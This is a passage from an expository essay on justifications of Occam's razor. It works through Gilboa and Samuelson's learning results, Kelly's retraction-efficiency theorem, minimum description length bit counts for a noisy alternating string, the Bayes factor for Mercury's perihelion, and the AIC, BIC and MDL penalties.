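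The right threshold depends on e, which the agent may not know. In Gilboa and Samuelson's procedure, the agent works out which theories it would have chosen under many different thresholds. Its choice settles down at thresholds below 1 − e but keeps changing at higher ones, where no theory lasts. The agent adopts the highest threshold at which some theory has stayed among the best throughout the last half of the history. This threshold converges to 1 − e, and so does the score, so the agent learns how much of the data to treat as noise. The procedure is impractical because it relies on an "oracle", an imaginary device that finds the best theories for each threshold. It can be adapted to error rates that vary over time, provided that their averages settle down.

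Statisticians usually combine fit and simplicity in a single score instead of using a threshold. Gilboa and Samuelson consider the criterion

l − αC,

where l is the logarithm of the theory's likelihood divided by the number of observations, C is its complexity and α is a fixed positive weight. Let e be 0.05, C the description length in bits and the logarithm base 2. In each period, a theory whose prediction is wrong loses about 4.25 bits compared with one whose prediction is right. A short theory that is right 90% of the time therefore has an l about 0.21 below that of the truth, which is right 95% of the time. If α = 0.01, the agent will prefer the short theory forever whenever the truth is more than about 21 bits longer. At α = 0.001 the limit is about 212 bits.

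Every fixed α thus excludes some true theories, however much data there is. Gilboa and Samuelson prove that the score approaches 1 − e as α tends to 0, at least for theories whose l settles down, which leaves out the ten peculiar ones. But at α = 0 the agent uses likelihood alone and scores 1/2. How small α has to be depends on the unknown truth, so nobody can know it in advance. Gilboa and Samuelson's own method avoids this problem by using the order only to break ties between theories. The two-part code avoids it by reducing the weight on length as the data accumulate. Dividing its sum of description length and fit by the number of observations n gives the same criterion with α = 1/n.

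### Agents that are computer programs

The agent that scores 1 in the deterministic world cannot be a computer program, because it considers only programs that always produce an answer, and no program can pick these out from all the others (Alan Turing's halting problem). Gilboa and Samuelson show that for any agent that is a program, there is a deterministic world, also a program, in which the agent does no better than chance. The world's program simulates the agent to compute its next prediction, then outputs the other bit. An agent that makes a definite prediction every time scores 0, and one that tosses a coin scores 1/2.

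Such a world is contrived, and Gilboa and Samuelson doubt that real data arise in this way. They prove that a program can reach a score of 1 if the world needs at most a fixed number of computing steps for each bit. The agent adds a penalty for running time to each theory's complexity, so it can skip programs that may never finish, and the penalty fades as the history grows. By their account, most deterministic models in the social sciences stay within such a limit on steps, but models of economic time series often don't, because their calculations get longer as the history does.

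### Almost any order will do

Neither proof depends on the theories being ordered by simplicity. Suppose somebody places the fourth-degree formula ahead of doubling. If the fifth number is 16, this person makes one mistake and drops the formula, while if it is 7, everyone who preferred doubling makes the mistake instead. Both end up with the same long-run score.

Gilboa and Samuelson accept this. Their earlier version, *Preferring Simplicity*, uses nearly the same model to argue for simplicity, but already allows that the order might come from aesthetic taste, plausibility or social norms. In the later version, they changed the title and thesis and wrote that the content of the criterion matters much less than how finely it discriminates, which is a more accurate description of what they prove.

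Their condition does rule out always preferring the more complex of two theories, because every theory would then have infinitely many others ahead of it. Prior probabilities obey a similar restriction, and *A Proof of Occam's Razor*, a post on the forum LessWrong, derives a version of the razor from it. At most 1,000 mutually exclusive hypotheses can have a prior of 1/1,000 or more, since otherwise the total would exceed 1. Suppose there are infinitely many such hypotheses but only finitely many at each level of complexity. Then, however priors are assigned and complexity is measured, any hypothesis with a positive prior is more probable than every hypothesis beyond some level of complexity.

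The conclusion is much weaker than the razor. One commenter on the post replaces complexity with an invented property called "flubbity". Below a complexity of one million, a hypothesis's flubbity is one million minus its complexity, and above that, it equals the complexity. The proof works equally well for flubbity, but preferring low flubbity means preferring the more complex hypothesis in every case people are likely to meet. The commenter also points out that one can take the few hypotheses that hold 99% of the prior, cut their combined weight to almost nothing and still satisfy the theorem. The post's author replies that a result meant to hold for every consistent prior could hardly be much stronger. The proof also relies on countable additivity, the rule that the probabilities of infinitely many exclusive hypotheses add up to the probability that one of them is true. Without this rule,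 every hypothesis could have probability 0.

One argument for preferring simpler theories starts with a prior that treats simple and complex models equally. In the earlier example, this prior left a model that allows two alternating strings eight times as probable as one that allows 16 strings. The philosopher Kevin Kelly thinks that this argument assumes what it is supposed to prove. He notes in *Learning, Simplicity, Truth, and Misinformation* (2005) that treating the two models equally means treating the individual possibilities within them unequally. If all 18 possibilities have the same prior, the complex model starts out eight times as probable, and after the data the two models are equally probable.

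### Fewest changes of mind

Kelly agrees that eventual success does not justify a bias towards simplicity, since learners can overcome almost any initial bias in the long run. He compares crediting a bias for eventual success to praising a flat tyre for getting someone to work, since the driver can always repair it. He wants a standard that is stricter than eventual success but doesn't assume that the truth is simple, so he proposes counting how often a learner has to take back an answer before reaching the truth.

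In his main example, a machine emits particles at irregular intervals. Only finitely many will appear, but nobody knows how many or when the last one will come. A scientist has to say what the total will be. If she follows Ockham's razor, she names the number seen so far and changes her answer at most once for each new particle.

Suppose a scientist has seen two particles and says there are three in total. If no third particle appears for a very long time, the scientist must eventually switch to "two", or they would never reach the truth if the total really is two. If the third particle then appears, they have to return to "three". They have now retracted twice, while a colleague who said "two" until the third particle appeared has retracted once. Any further particles can force both to retract equally often, so the first scientist never makes up the difference.

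*A New Solution to the Puzzle of Simplicity* (Kelly, 2007) generalizes this by proving that a method reaches the truth efficiently if and only if it always chooses the simplest theory compatible with experience and keeps it as long as it remains the simplest. Efficiency here means keeping down, in the worst case, the number of retractions, how late they occur, and the number of false answers.

Kelly defines "simplest", a term the theorem depends on, without reference to description length. In the version given in *Ockham Efficiency Theorem for Stochastic Empirical Methods* (Mayo-Wilson and Kelly, 2010), theories differ in the effects they predict. An effect may take arbitrarily long to appear, but once seen it stays on record. Examples are a new particle and a measurement that rules out every straight line, so that scientists must consider curves. One theory is simpler than another if a world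 in which the second is true can look, for an arbitrarily long time, like a world in which the first is true. A theory's complexity is the number of steps in the longest chain of theories, each simpler than the next, that leads up to it. If several theories are equally simple, a scientist who follows the razor suspends judgment.

*Kevin T. Kelly's Ockham Efficiency Theorem*, another LessWrong post, illustrates how far Kelly's razor departs from a preference for brevity. Suppose whole numbers are written using only 1s, addition and multiplication. Twelve is (1+1+1)·(1+1+1+1), which takes seven 1s, while eleven takes eight. A scientist who had seen eleven particles and wanted the shortest description would have a reason to say there are twelve. A scientist following Kelly's razor would say eleven, because a world with twelve particles can look like a world with eleven, but not the other way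 round.

The proof uses an imaginary opponent who controls the data. The opponent shows nothing new until the scientist accepts the simplest theory, then reveals one effect and waits until the scientist accepts the next theory, and so on up the chain. Every method that is sure to reach the truth must eventually accept each theory in turn. A scientist who starts too high on the chain must first go back to the simplest theory, and so makes at least one extra retraction.

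Mayo-Wilson and Kelly show that a scientist can't do better by choosing at random, although random choice does improve the worst case in rock-paper-scissors. If a method's probability of giving the true answer tends to 1, the opponent can wait at each step until the method almost certainly gives the theory that currently fits, then reveal the next effect. The razor does best whether retractions are counted as the expected number of changes of answer or as the total drop in the probability of giving each answer. Tossing a coin at every stage to decide between the simplest theory and no answer only adds retractions.

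Kelly's argument depends entirely on worst cases. If a third particle appears immediately after the hasty scientist says "three", that scientist has retracted nothing and the cautious colleague has retracted once. Fitzpatrick (2013), in *Kelly on Ockham's Razor and Truth-Finding Efficiency*, points out that Kelly does not claim the razor gives fewer retractions on average. One commenter on the LessWrong post complains that an opponent who produces the worst case seems designed to favor Ockham.

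There is no limit to the number of particles, so every method's worst case over all possible worlds is infinitely many retractions. Mayo-Wilson and Kelly therefore compare methods separately within each group of equally complex worlds, just as, they argue, programmers compare running times on inputs of the same length. The grouping affects the comparison, because the hasty scientist sometimes does better when methods are compared world by world.

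The theorem also depends on counting retractions. Mayo-Wilson and Kelly show that counting only false answers barely distinguishes the methods. A scientist who follows the razor gives no false answers if the simplest remaining theory is true. In more complex worlds, any method can give any number of false answers, because the opponent can delay the next effect until the method has repeated a false theory that many times. Counting false answers is the measure closest to Gilboa and Samuelson's score, and by that measure simplicity has an advantage only when the simplest remaining theory is true.

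Kelly defends the importance of retractions by pointing out that scientific journals treat a retracted article as a serious failure. He also argues that a claim is verifiable if one can start by saying "no" and be sure of needing at most one change of mind, to "yes". If it matters whether a claim is verifiable, then one change of mind matters, and so does each further one. Fitzpatrick is willing to grant that minimizing retractions may be a genuine aim of inquiry, but he objects that this gives no reason to trust the simplest theory's predictions. Engineers who declare an aircraft safe rely on the accepted theory being right about the next flight. If the theory fails, it doesn't help them to know that they will reach a better one with the fewest retractions.

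Kelly sees it as an advantage that his notion of simplicity depends on the question and not on the language. The standard test is Goodman's riddle about emeralds. An emerald is "grue" if it is green and first observed before some date, or blue and first observed later. Suppose that either all emeralds are green or all are grue for some date. A scientist who says "green" until a blue emerald turns up will retract at most once. One who starts with grue for the date 2050 may have to switch to "green" when emeralds first observed after 2050 are still green, then retract again when blue ones appear in 2060. Redescribing the colours in terms of grue doesn't change the number of retractions.

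Which answer is simplest depends on the question. Kelly says that any refutable law is the simplest answer when the question is only whether that law is true. So if emeralds could turn out to have any sequence of colours, and a scientist asks only whether all of them are grue with the date 2050, a scientist following the razor should answer "yes" until an exception appears. Kelly thinks this explains why statisticians treat a precise hypothesis as the default in a test. It also means that his theorem supports a hypothesis only relative to a question, and it doesn't determine which questions scientists should ask.

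Shalizi, a friend of Kelly's, writes in his notebook *Occam's razor*, last updated in April 2026, that Kelly's work is nearly the only justification of the razor he knows that neither begs the question nor makes massive assumptions about the world. But he thinks the link between the razor and efficient progress towards the truth isn't obviously correct, and he finds the theorems' definitions of "complexity" and "faster" less than compelling. He expects these problems to be solvable. The separate comparison within each complexity group looks like a good example of what bothers him.

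The proofs assume that new effects refute theories outright, which is a more immediate difficulty for choosing between deterministic and probabilistic models. No finite string of bits can refute the theory "alternates, with 5% errors", because that theory gives every finite string a positive probability. Kelly proposed in 2005 to count a retraction whenever a method probably outputs one theory at one sample size and probably outputs another at a larger one. Mayo-Wilson and Kelly still described covering the statistical case as an ambition in 2010, and Fitzpatrick reported in 2013 that the analysis did not cover it.

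## How randomness shortens a model

No finite string of bits can refute the model "alternates, with 5% errors", so comparing it with an exact model requires a measure that works for both. The length of the two-part code is such a measure. It is L(H) − log₂ P(x | H) bits, where L(H) is the number of bits needed to describe the model H, and −log₂ P(x | H) is the number needed to encode the data x using that model. Choosing the model with the smallest total is called the minimum description length (MDL) principle. Grünwald's *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle* credits it mainly to the statistician Jorma Rissanen. A probabilistic model needs bits for the data that an exact model does not, but its own description can be much shorter.

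### The alternating string, bit by bit

Under the fair coin model, the 1,000-bit string with its 50 exceptions takes one bit per place to encode, or 1,000 bits in total. Any shorter description has to use the alternation. Saying "alternates, starting with 0" takes only a few bits, which we can leave out of the comparison because the two models that follow both need them.

A deterministic model adds a list of the exceptions. Naming one place out of 1,000 takes about 10 bits, so naming 50 would take about 500. But such a list also records the order of the places, which the reader doesn't need, and 50 places can be ordered in about 2²¹⁴ ways. Numbering all the possible sets of 50 places and stating only the number of the right set takes fewer bits. There are about 2²⁸² sets, so this takes about 282 bits. The reader also needs to know how many exceptions there are, which could be anything from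 0 to 1,000. Stating that takes log₂ 1,001, or about 10 bits, so the total is about 292. Boullé, Clérot and Hue (2016), in *Revisiting enumerative two-part crude MDL for Bernoulli and multinomial distributions (Extended version)*, call this an enumerative code.

The probabilistic model replaces the list with an error rate. An exception has probability 0.05 and takes −log₂ 0.05, or 4.32, bits to encode. A regular bit has probability 0.95 and takes 0.074 bits. The 50 exceptions therefore take 216 bits, and the 950 regular bits take 70. Stating the error rate takes about 5 more, for a total of 291.

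| Model | Bits for the model | Bits for the data | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Copy of the string | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Alternates, with a list of 50 exceptions | 292 | 0 | 292 |
| Alternates, with 5% errors | 5 | 286 | 291 |

The noisy model takes about four more bits than the list to locate the exceptions, because it also allows for strings with 49, 51 or any other number of exceptions. A source with a 5% error rate makes exactly 50 errors in only 5.8% of strings of this length, and −log₂ 0.058 is 4.1 bits. But stating the error rate takes about five fewer bits than stating the exact number of exceptions, so the two differences nearly cancel.

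They cancel exactly if no rate is chosen. Boullé and his co-authors average the noisy model over all rates from 0 to 1, weighting each equally, and find that the resulting code is as long as the enumerative one for every string. For the alternating string, both take 292.2 bits. A forecaster who learns the rate along the way also gets this length. If j of the first i bits were exceptions, the forecaster assigns probability (j + 1)/(i + 2) to an exception at the next place. This probability starts at 1/2 and settles near 5%. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) calls this kind of code prequential and recommends it because nobody has to state a parameter. It also notes that two-part codes are generally not the shortest available. They contain one description of the string that uses a rate of 4%, another that uses 5%, and so on, although one would be enough.

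Making the model probabilistic therefore barely reduces the total length, but it moves about 286 bits from the model to the data. This matters because people use only the model to predict new bits. If the string grows to 10,000 bits with 500 exceptions, the list and the number of exceptions together take about 2,870 bits, while the rate takes only about 7. If the list is supposed to be complete, the next exception reduces the deterministic model's likelihood to 0 and someone has to write a new list, while the noisy model stays the same.

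The short model is also easier to learn, by the argument behind the Occam bound. A learner who specifies a rate with 5 bits chooses among 32 models, while one who places 50 exceptions chooses among 2²⁸² arrangements.

### Theories with error tables

Hutter (2010), in *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)*, applies the same accounting to scientific theories. He treats everything an observer has experienced as one long string of bits, and a theory as a program meant to print that string. Among programs that print it perfectly, he prefers the shortest. No existing theory of the world does this, so he extends the comparison to partial, approximate or probabilistic theories.

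A partial theory predicts only some of the observations. The heliocentric model, for example, predicts the positions of planets but not of cars. Hutter completes such a theory with a table of all the bits it fails to predict, and adds the table's length to the theory's. When comparing two theories, one can leave out the bits that neither predicts, since they add the same amount to both.

An approximate theory makes slightly wrong predictions throughout its domain. Suppose astronomers record the positions of planets as binary numbers with a fixed number of digits. Einstein's theory gets more of these digits right than Newton's, so its table of errors is shorter. Sometimes a program can correct such errors better than a table. For example, the binary numbers 0.0111 and 0.1000 differ by only 1/16, but all four digits after the point are different. Hutter therefore allows a correction program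 in place of the table, and in this case the program could add 1/16.

A probabilistic theory gives each possible history a probability P, and the term −log₂ P replaces the table of errors. Hutter remarks that the noise corresponds to the errors and the logarithm to the table that lists them. The alternating string shows how close this correspondence can be. If a theory's errors have no pattern, the total number of bits is nearly the same whether an astronomer tabulates them or treats them as random.

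Hutter's main example is the dispute about whether the Earth or the Sun is at the centre. His data are all the astronomical tables available in 1600. The geocentric model describes the sky more or less as people see it. The heliocentric model has simpler orbits, but it needs an extra program to convert positions around the Sun into positions seen from the Earth. If both models were perfect, the heliocentric one would be better only if its simpler orbits saved more bits than this program added. Any prediction errors also count against the model that makes them. Hutter concludes that the heliocentric model's greater accuracy clearly makes it superior, but he doesn't count the bits for either model. He also notes that Copernicus's version did not at first predict better than the geocentric model, so it would have been preferable only if it was shorter. The advantage in accuracy came with Kepler's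 refinements.

An exact theory can also beat a random one. Hutter considers the string

1100100100001111110110101010,

which looks like a record of coin flips. The fair coin model is very short and needs 28 bits for the data. The string is in fact the beginning of π in binary, and a program that calculates π needs no bits for the data at all, though the program itself is longer. If it is longer by 300 bits, say, the coin gives the shorter total for these 28 digits, and π gives the shorter total for any stretch of more than 300. A list of exceptions never gains on the noisy model in this way, because it grows along with the data, whereas the program for π stays the same length.

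The same test applies to the 50 exceptions in the alternating string. If they had fallen on every twentieth place, a deterministic model could have specified them in perhaps 20 bits, saving about 270. Treating the exceptions as noise makes sense only while nobody has a rule that specifies them in fewer than about 291 bits. The same is true of quantum theory on a much larger scale. Hutter points out that its equations are short, but that specifying the outcomes it leaves to chance takes a huge number of bits.

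### "Everything happened exactly as it did"

The most literal model is that everything happened exactly as it did, which gives the data a likelihood of 1. That sentence is short, but "as it did" stands for the entire data, and reconstructing the string requires writing out all those bits. The model therefore takes 1,000 bits to describe, after which the data needs no more. The total is also 1,000 bits with the fair-coin model, which takes no bits to describe but leaves all 1,000 for the data, so neither model achieves any compression.

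Eliezer Yudkowsky discusses a similar trick in a popular essay also called *Occam's razor*. The novelist Robert Heinlein had objected that the simplest explanation of anything is that the lady down the street is a witch and did it. Yudkowsky asks what somebody would have to tell a friend to explain the sequence 0101010101 this way. They would have to say that she is a witch and made the sequence come out as 0101010101, so mentioning the witch only makes the message longer. One reader objected that a witch might be more likely to produce a regular sequence than an irregular one, which would save some bits. Another replied that the saving would then come entirely from the regularity, which one could describe without mentioning the witch.

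Yudkowsky also gives an informal rule for trading simplicity against fit, which is that each extra bit of model must at least double the likelihood. The rule follows from the two-part code, in which an extra bit in L(H) shortens the total only if −log₂ P(x | H) falls by more than one. Suppose a coin lands HTTHHT. The hypothesis that somebody fixed the coin to land in exactly this way fits 64 times better than the hypothesis that it is fair. Since 64 is 2⁶, the better fit removes six bits, but storing the six results adds six bits to the model, so the total is no shorter. If people didn't count those six added bits, Yudkowsky warns, they would sooner or later conclude that all fair coins are fixed.

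The rule also shows why patching a noisy model one error at a time is a bad idea. If somebody correctly adds "and place 417 is certainly an exception" to "alternates, with 5% errors", the probability of that bit rises from 0.05 to 1, so the likelihood grows by a factor of 20. But naming the place takes about 10 bits, which only a factor of about 1,000 would justify. Listing all 50 exceptions does better, saving nearly as many bits as it adds. Since the order of the places no longer matters, each exception takes less than 6 bits to list. The complete list also makes the other 950 places certain, which saves the 70 bits needed to encode them under the noisy model.

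Grünwald argues that a bit of model should count for exactly as much as a bit of data, because encoding the data with lengths other than −log₂ P could lead to the wrong model even in the easiest cases. Suppose a statistician used different code lengths for the data under H. By the Kraft inequality, those lengths would correspond to some other distribution, H′. Data from H′ would then get their shortest description from the code assigned to H, and the statistician could keep choosing H however much data arrived. With lengths of −log₂ P, a statistician who has finitely many candidates, one of them true, will almost certainly end up choosing the true one.

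A verbatim hypothesis can look like a law of nature. In 1608 Galileo rolled a ball down a slope from various heights and measured how far it flew after leaving it. *Ockham's Razor and Bayesian Analysis* (Jefferys and Berger, 1992) compares two formulas for seven of his measurements. A quadratic formula comes close to all seven, and a sixth-degree polynomial fits them exactly. But the polynomial has seven coefficients, one for each measurement, so writing them down takes about as many digits as writing down the distances. Its predictions for greater heights are also implausible. Jefferys and Berger add that one quadratic formula can describe many sets of data reasonably well, whereas the polynomial would need new coefficients for each.

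These comparisons are meaningful only if the code was fixed before anyone saw the data. Grünwald notes that one can always design a code afterwards that encodes the observed string as the single digit 1. Even with a code fixed in advance, the hypothesis that the data were copied can be short if the original already exists. Jefferys and Berger describe how publishers of mathematical tables used to catch plagiarists. In a table of 1,000 sines, calculated to five decimal places and rounded to four, about 100 entries would end in a 5 before rounding, and the compiler rounded these up or down at random. A rival's table would match all these roundings with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰ if it was calculated independently, and with probability 1 if it was copied. Someone who already has the first table needs only a few bits to identify it as the source, and saves the 100 bits needed to encode the roundings if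 the tables were independent.

### How precisely to state a number

The noisy model has to specify its rate, 5%, and each further digit takes more bits. The best-fitting rate for 1,000 observations is always a multiple of 1/1,000 between 0 and 1, so specifying it exactly takes about 10 bits, which is more precision than necessary.

Suppose the frequency of exceptions in the data is p but the model states the rate q. The mistake costs n · D(p ‖ q) bits over n observations, where D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. For small differences, this is approximately

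n · (p − q)² / (2 ln 2 · p(1 − p)).

Using a rate of 4.5% or 5.5% instead of 5% adds about 0.4 bits to the encoded length of the 1,000 observations. A rate of 6% adds about 1.4 bits, and a rate of 10% adds about 24.

Now imagine that the code offers a grid of possible rates and the statistician picks the nearest one. Halving the distance between neighbouring rates doubles their number, which adds one bit to the model. It also halves the rounding error and so cuts the loss to about a quarter. This is worthwhile while the loss is several bits, but not once it has fallen below one. Since the loss is proportional to n times the square of the rounding error, four times as much data justifies a grid twice as fine. The best spacing is therefore proportional to 1/√n, the number of rates on the grid is proportional to √n, and stating one of them takes

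½ log₂ n

bits, plus a small constant that does not depend on n. For 1,000 observations, ½ log₂ n is about 5 bits, and for a million it is about 10. Boullé and colleagues also consider the code whose worst-case excess over the best-fitting rate is as small as possible. By their formula, the excess is ½ log₂(πn/2), or 5.3 bits for n = 1,000.

There is also a statistical reason to stop there. *The Minimum Description Length Principle and Model Selection in Spectropolarimetry* explains that it makes no sense to state a parameter more precisely than its standard error, the typical error of an estimate from a sample of size n, which shrinks as 1/√n. For a rate of 5% and 1,000 observations, the standard error is about 0.7 percentage points, so a third or fourth digit of the rate would describe chance variation in the sample.

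Counting the bits needed to state a parameter prevents anyone from hiding a whole list of exceptions in its later digits and calling the model simple because it has only one parameter. The sine curves sin(αx), for example, can match any labelling of suitably chosen points by varying α alone. There are 2ⁿ ways to label n points, so matching them all requires at least 2ⁿ different values of α, and most of these take about n bits or more to state. By description length, a sine curve that matches arbitrary labels is therefore usually no simpler than the labels themselves.

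Models with several parameters normally need ½ log₂ n bits for each, so an extra parameter shortens the total description only if it improves the fit by more than that. Grünwald's running example is a Markov chain, a model in which the probabilities for the next bit depend only on the last k bits, which gives it 2ᵏ parameters. A chain that depends on the last bit alone has two, the error rate after a 0 and the error rate after a 1, and can describe the alternating string in about 480 bits. That is much better than the fair coin but much worse than 291 bits, because each isolated exception breaks the alternation twice, once on either side. Looking back further allows a better fit, but at k = 5 the chain already has 32 parameters, which take about 160 bits. Grünwald observes that if fit alone mattered, the winner would typically be the verbatim hypothesis again, in the form of a chain that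 depends on all the preceding bits and gives the observed string probability 1.

Half a logarithm per parameter overstates the description length if different settings give the same predictions. Suppose a model calculates its error rate as a · b, with two adjustable numbers a and b. Many pairs give 5%, and the description can state any pair that comes close enough, so the two numbers together take about as many bits as one. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) proves for such cases in general that there is a two-part code whose excess length grows as λ log n, apart from smaller terms. λ depends on how large a share of the possible settings gives nearly the right predictions. If the share is larger, the parameters need less precision and their description can be shorter.

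### What a sharp prediction earns

Jefferys and Berger consider a friend, known for practical jokes, who tosses a coin to decide who does a chore and gets heads. They compare the hypotheses that the coin has two heads and that it is fair. A two-headed coin lands heads with probability 1 and a fair coin with probability 1/2, so each head adds one bit of evidence for the two-headed coin. Five heads in a row are 32 times more probable with a two-headed coin than with a fair one, though a single tail would have ruled out the two-headed coin.

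Few scientific theories make predictions as strict as that, because measurements contain errors. Jefferys and Berger's main example is the orbit of Mercury. Its perihelion, the point where the planet comes closest to the Sun, slowly moves around the Sun. By the nineteenth century, astronomers could explain all but about 40 arcseconds per century of this movement (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). Some suspected an undiscovered planet, which they called Vulcan, and others a ring of matter around the Sun or a slight flattening of the Sun itself. Simon Newcomb suggested that gravity might not weaken exactly with the square of the distance. Each proposal contained a quantity that its supporters could adjust to match the observed movement. Einstein's general theory of relativity, published in 1915, had no such quantity and predicted 42.9 arcseconds per century.

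Jefferys and Berger take the measured value from a 1921 paper by the astronomer Charles Lane Poor, who was arguing against relativity. Poor gave 41.6 arcseconds, with an uncertainty that corresponds to a standard deviation of 2.0. Without an allowance for error, this value would have refuted Einstein's prediction. If the errors follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), the measured value has a probability density of 0.16 per arcsecond under Einstein's theory.

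The predictions of the adjustable theories are harder to specify. Jefferys and Berger combine these theories into one "fudged Newtonian" theory, which could have accommodated a movement in either direction. Small values were more believable than large ones, since an effect of 100 arcseconds would also have disturbed the orbits of Venus, the Earth and Mars enough for astronomers to notice. Jefferys and Berger therefore use a normal distribution centred on zero with a standard deviation of 50. It gives the measured value a density of only 0.0056, because it spreads its probability over many other values. The ratio of the two densities, which statisticians call the Bayes factor, is 28.6 in favour of Einstein, or 4.8 bits.

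The fudged theory fits better than Einstein's if one can choose its adjustable quantity after the measurement. With that quantity set to exactly 41.6, the theory reaches a density of 0.20, compared with Einstein's 0.16. But its average density over all the values it allowed beforehand is about 35 times lower than 0.20. The physicist David MacKay, in *david mackay and occams razor* (2011), describes the likelihood of an adjustable model as the likelihood of its best fit multiplied by an "Occam factor", which is about 1/35 here. According to *Bayesian model selection*, this factor compares the range of parameter values that the data still allow with the range that was possible before.

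A factor of 1/35 is a penalty of 5.1 bits. Like the 5 bits for the error rate of the alternating string, it is the penalty for a number that the theory does not supply and that has to be estimated from the data. The fudged theory gains 0.3 bits by fitting better and loses 5.1 for the adjustment, so Einstein's theory is 4.8 bits ahead.

The standard deviation of 50 looks arbitrary, as Jefferys and Berger admit, so they try every possible value and find that the Bayes factor never falls below 27.76. They also show that the factor is at least about 15 for any distribution, normal or not, that is symmetric around zero and falls off on both sides. These limits still depend on centring the distribution on zero. If a rival theory had predicted, before anyone measured the movement, that it was equally likely to be anywhere between 35 and 50 arcseconds, the Bayes factor in Einstein's favour would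 have been only about 2.4. The Bayes factor also leaves out the prior probabilities. A person who thought relativity a thousand times less probable than the fudged theory before seeing the measurement would still have thought the fudged theory more probable afterwards.

Einstein's theory made the riskier prediction. If Poor had reported 30 arcseconds with the same uncertainty, the Bayes factor would have favored the fudged theory by about 36 million to one. Einstein's theory has the advantage only if the measurement falls within about five arcseconds of 42.9. But if an instrument ten times as precise had found a value the same number of standard deviations from the prediction, the Bayes factor in favor of Einstein's theory would have risen from 28.6 to about 290. The fudged theory's adjustable quantity would have needed one more decimal digit, which takes 3.3 bits, while Einstein's prediction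 would have needed no adjustment.

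## When a simpler, slightly wrong model is the better choice

Suppose the exceptions in the alternating string follow an exact rule that takes 500 bits to write down. "Alternates, with 5% errors" is then false, because it treats the exceptions as random when they aren't. But it still gives the shorter description of the 1,000 bits, at about 291 bits in total. The exact rule becomes the better choice only with more data, and we can calculate how much more.

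### Where the exact rule overtakes the noisy model

The noisy model may still be approximately correct, in the sense that its Kullback-Leibler divergence from the truth is small. Since the true process gives every actual bit probability 1, this divergence is simply the average number of bits that the noisy model needs for each observation:

0.95 × 0.074 + 0.05 × 4.32 = 0.286.

With n observations, the noisy model therefore needs 0.286n bits, while the exact rule needs 500 bits however large n is. The totals are equal at about 1,750 observations. (The five or six bits that state the error rate bring this forward by about 20 observations.)

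The crossover is also roughly the point at which a learner could identify the rule. There are 2⁵⁰⁰ possible rules of 500 bits. If each put exceptions to the alternation at a random 5% of places, any one of them would match n bits of the string with a probability of about 2^(−0.286n). After 1,000 bits, about 2²¹⁴ rules would match by accident, and the data would not distinguish the true rule from the others. A learner who picked one of these would probably mislabel 9.5% of later bits, missing nearly all the real exceptions and predicting about as many in the wrong places, while one who expected the alternation to continue would mislabel only 5%. At 1,750 bits the expected number of accidental matches falls to about one, and soon afterwards a rule that matches is almost certainly the true one.

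If nobody can specify the exceptions without listing them, more data never makes the more complex model the better choice, because the list grows as fast as the number of bits needed to encode the noise in the simpler model.

Many cases lie in between. Suppose that a further 30 bits are enough to describe which half of the places can have exceptions, and that 10% of the bits at those places are exceptions. A model that includes this information still treats the exceptions as noise, but it needs only 0.235 bits per observation. Leaving out the few bits that state error rates, the totals are:

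| Model | Bits for the model | Divergence per observation | Total, n = 100 | Total, n = 1,000 | Total, n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternates, with 5% errors | 0 | 0.286 | 29 | 286 | 2,864 |
| Alternates, with 10% errors in one half of the places | 30 | 0.235 | 53 | 264 | 2,375 |
| Exact rule | 500 | 0 | 500 | 500 | 500 |

The simplest model is best up to about 580 observations, the intermediate one from there to about 2,000, and the exact rule after that.

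### The index of resolvability

Barron and Cover (1991), in *Minimum complexity density estimation*, turned this kind of comparison into a general theory. Let p be the true distribution, and let the candidates be a list of models q with description lengths L(q) in a prefix-free code. The index of resolvability is

R_n(p) = min over q of [ L(q)/n + D(p ‖ q) ].

(The paper's introduction misprinted this formula, which is shown here as it appears in Barron and Cover's correction of the same year.) The first term is the model's length divided by the number of observations, n, and the second is the divergence per observation. The index for each column of the table is the column's smallest total divided by n. It falls from 0.286 at 100 observations to 0.264 at 1,000 and 0.05 at 10,000.

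No code can use fewer bits per observation on average than the entropy of p. Barron and Cover proved that a statistician who always picks the model with the shortest total description exceeds this minimum by at most R_n(p) bits per observation on average. This holds because any fixed model q would exceed the minimum by L(q)/n + D(p ‖ q) on average, and picking the shortest description for each data set can't do worse on average than always using the same q.

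Their other result is that the chosen model approaches the truth at a rate bounded by the index. Distance here is the squared Hellinger distance, the sum of (√p(x) − √q(x))² over all outcomes x. It never exceeds 2, even when a model wrongly gives some rare outcome probability 0, whereas the divergence would then be infinite. The observations must be independent draws from p, and the statistician must fix the code before seeing them. (The alternating string meets the first condition if the learner sees bits at randomly chosen positions, as in the Occam bound.) The description lengths also need a little slack, and multiplying them all by a fixed factor greater than 1 provides enough. Zhang (2006), in *From ε-entropy to KL-entropy*, later improved some classical convergence results of this kind.

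The true model doesn't have to be on the list. Suppose the exceptions really are random and no finite description can state their rate exactly. A description of about ½ log₂ n bits can approximate the rate with a divergence of around 1/n, which makes the index roughly (½ log₂ n)/n, or 0.005 bits at n = 1,000. The index tends to zero whenever the list contains models arbitrarily close to p, however long their descriptions become. But if every model on the list is at least some fixed divergence away from p, the index never falls below that divergence, and the theorem no longer guarantees that the statistician will end up with the best model available.

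### Three exchange rates between simplicity and fit

Statisticians usually compare models that have adjustable parameters, and they need to know how much an extra parameter must improve the fit to be worth including. The best-known answers are Akaike's information criterion (AIC), the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which Gideon Schwarz published in 1978, and minimum description length (MDL). All three add a penalty to the fit of the best-fitting member of a family of models and choose the family with the smallest sum. Expressed in bits, the penalties are:

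| Criterion | Penalty per parameter | n = 1,000 | n = 1,000,000 | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIC | 1.44 bits | 1.44 | 1.44 | Predict new data well |
| BIC | ½ log₂ n bits | 5.0 | 10.0 | Find the most probable family |
| MDL | ½ log₂ n bits, plus a term that depends on the family | about 5 | about 10 | Describe the data briefly |

AIC's penalty corrects for a bias. Someone who estimates an error rate from a sample picks the rate that fits that sample best. On average, this rate fits the sample 0.72 bits better than the true rate does, and fits a new sample of the same size 0.72 bits worse. The fit to the old sample therefore overstates the fit to the new one by an average of 1.44 bits. Each further parameter adds the same bias, which doesn't depend on n as long as n is large.

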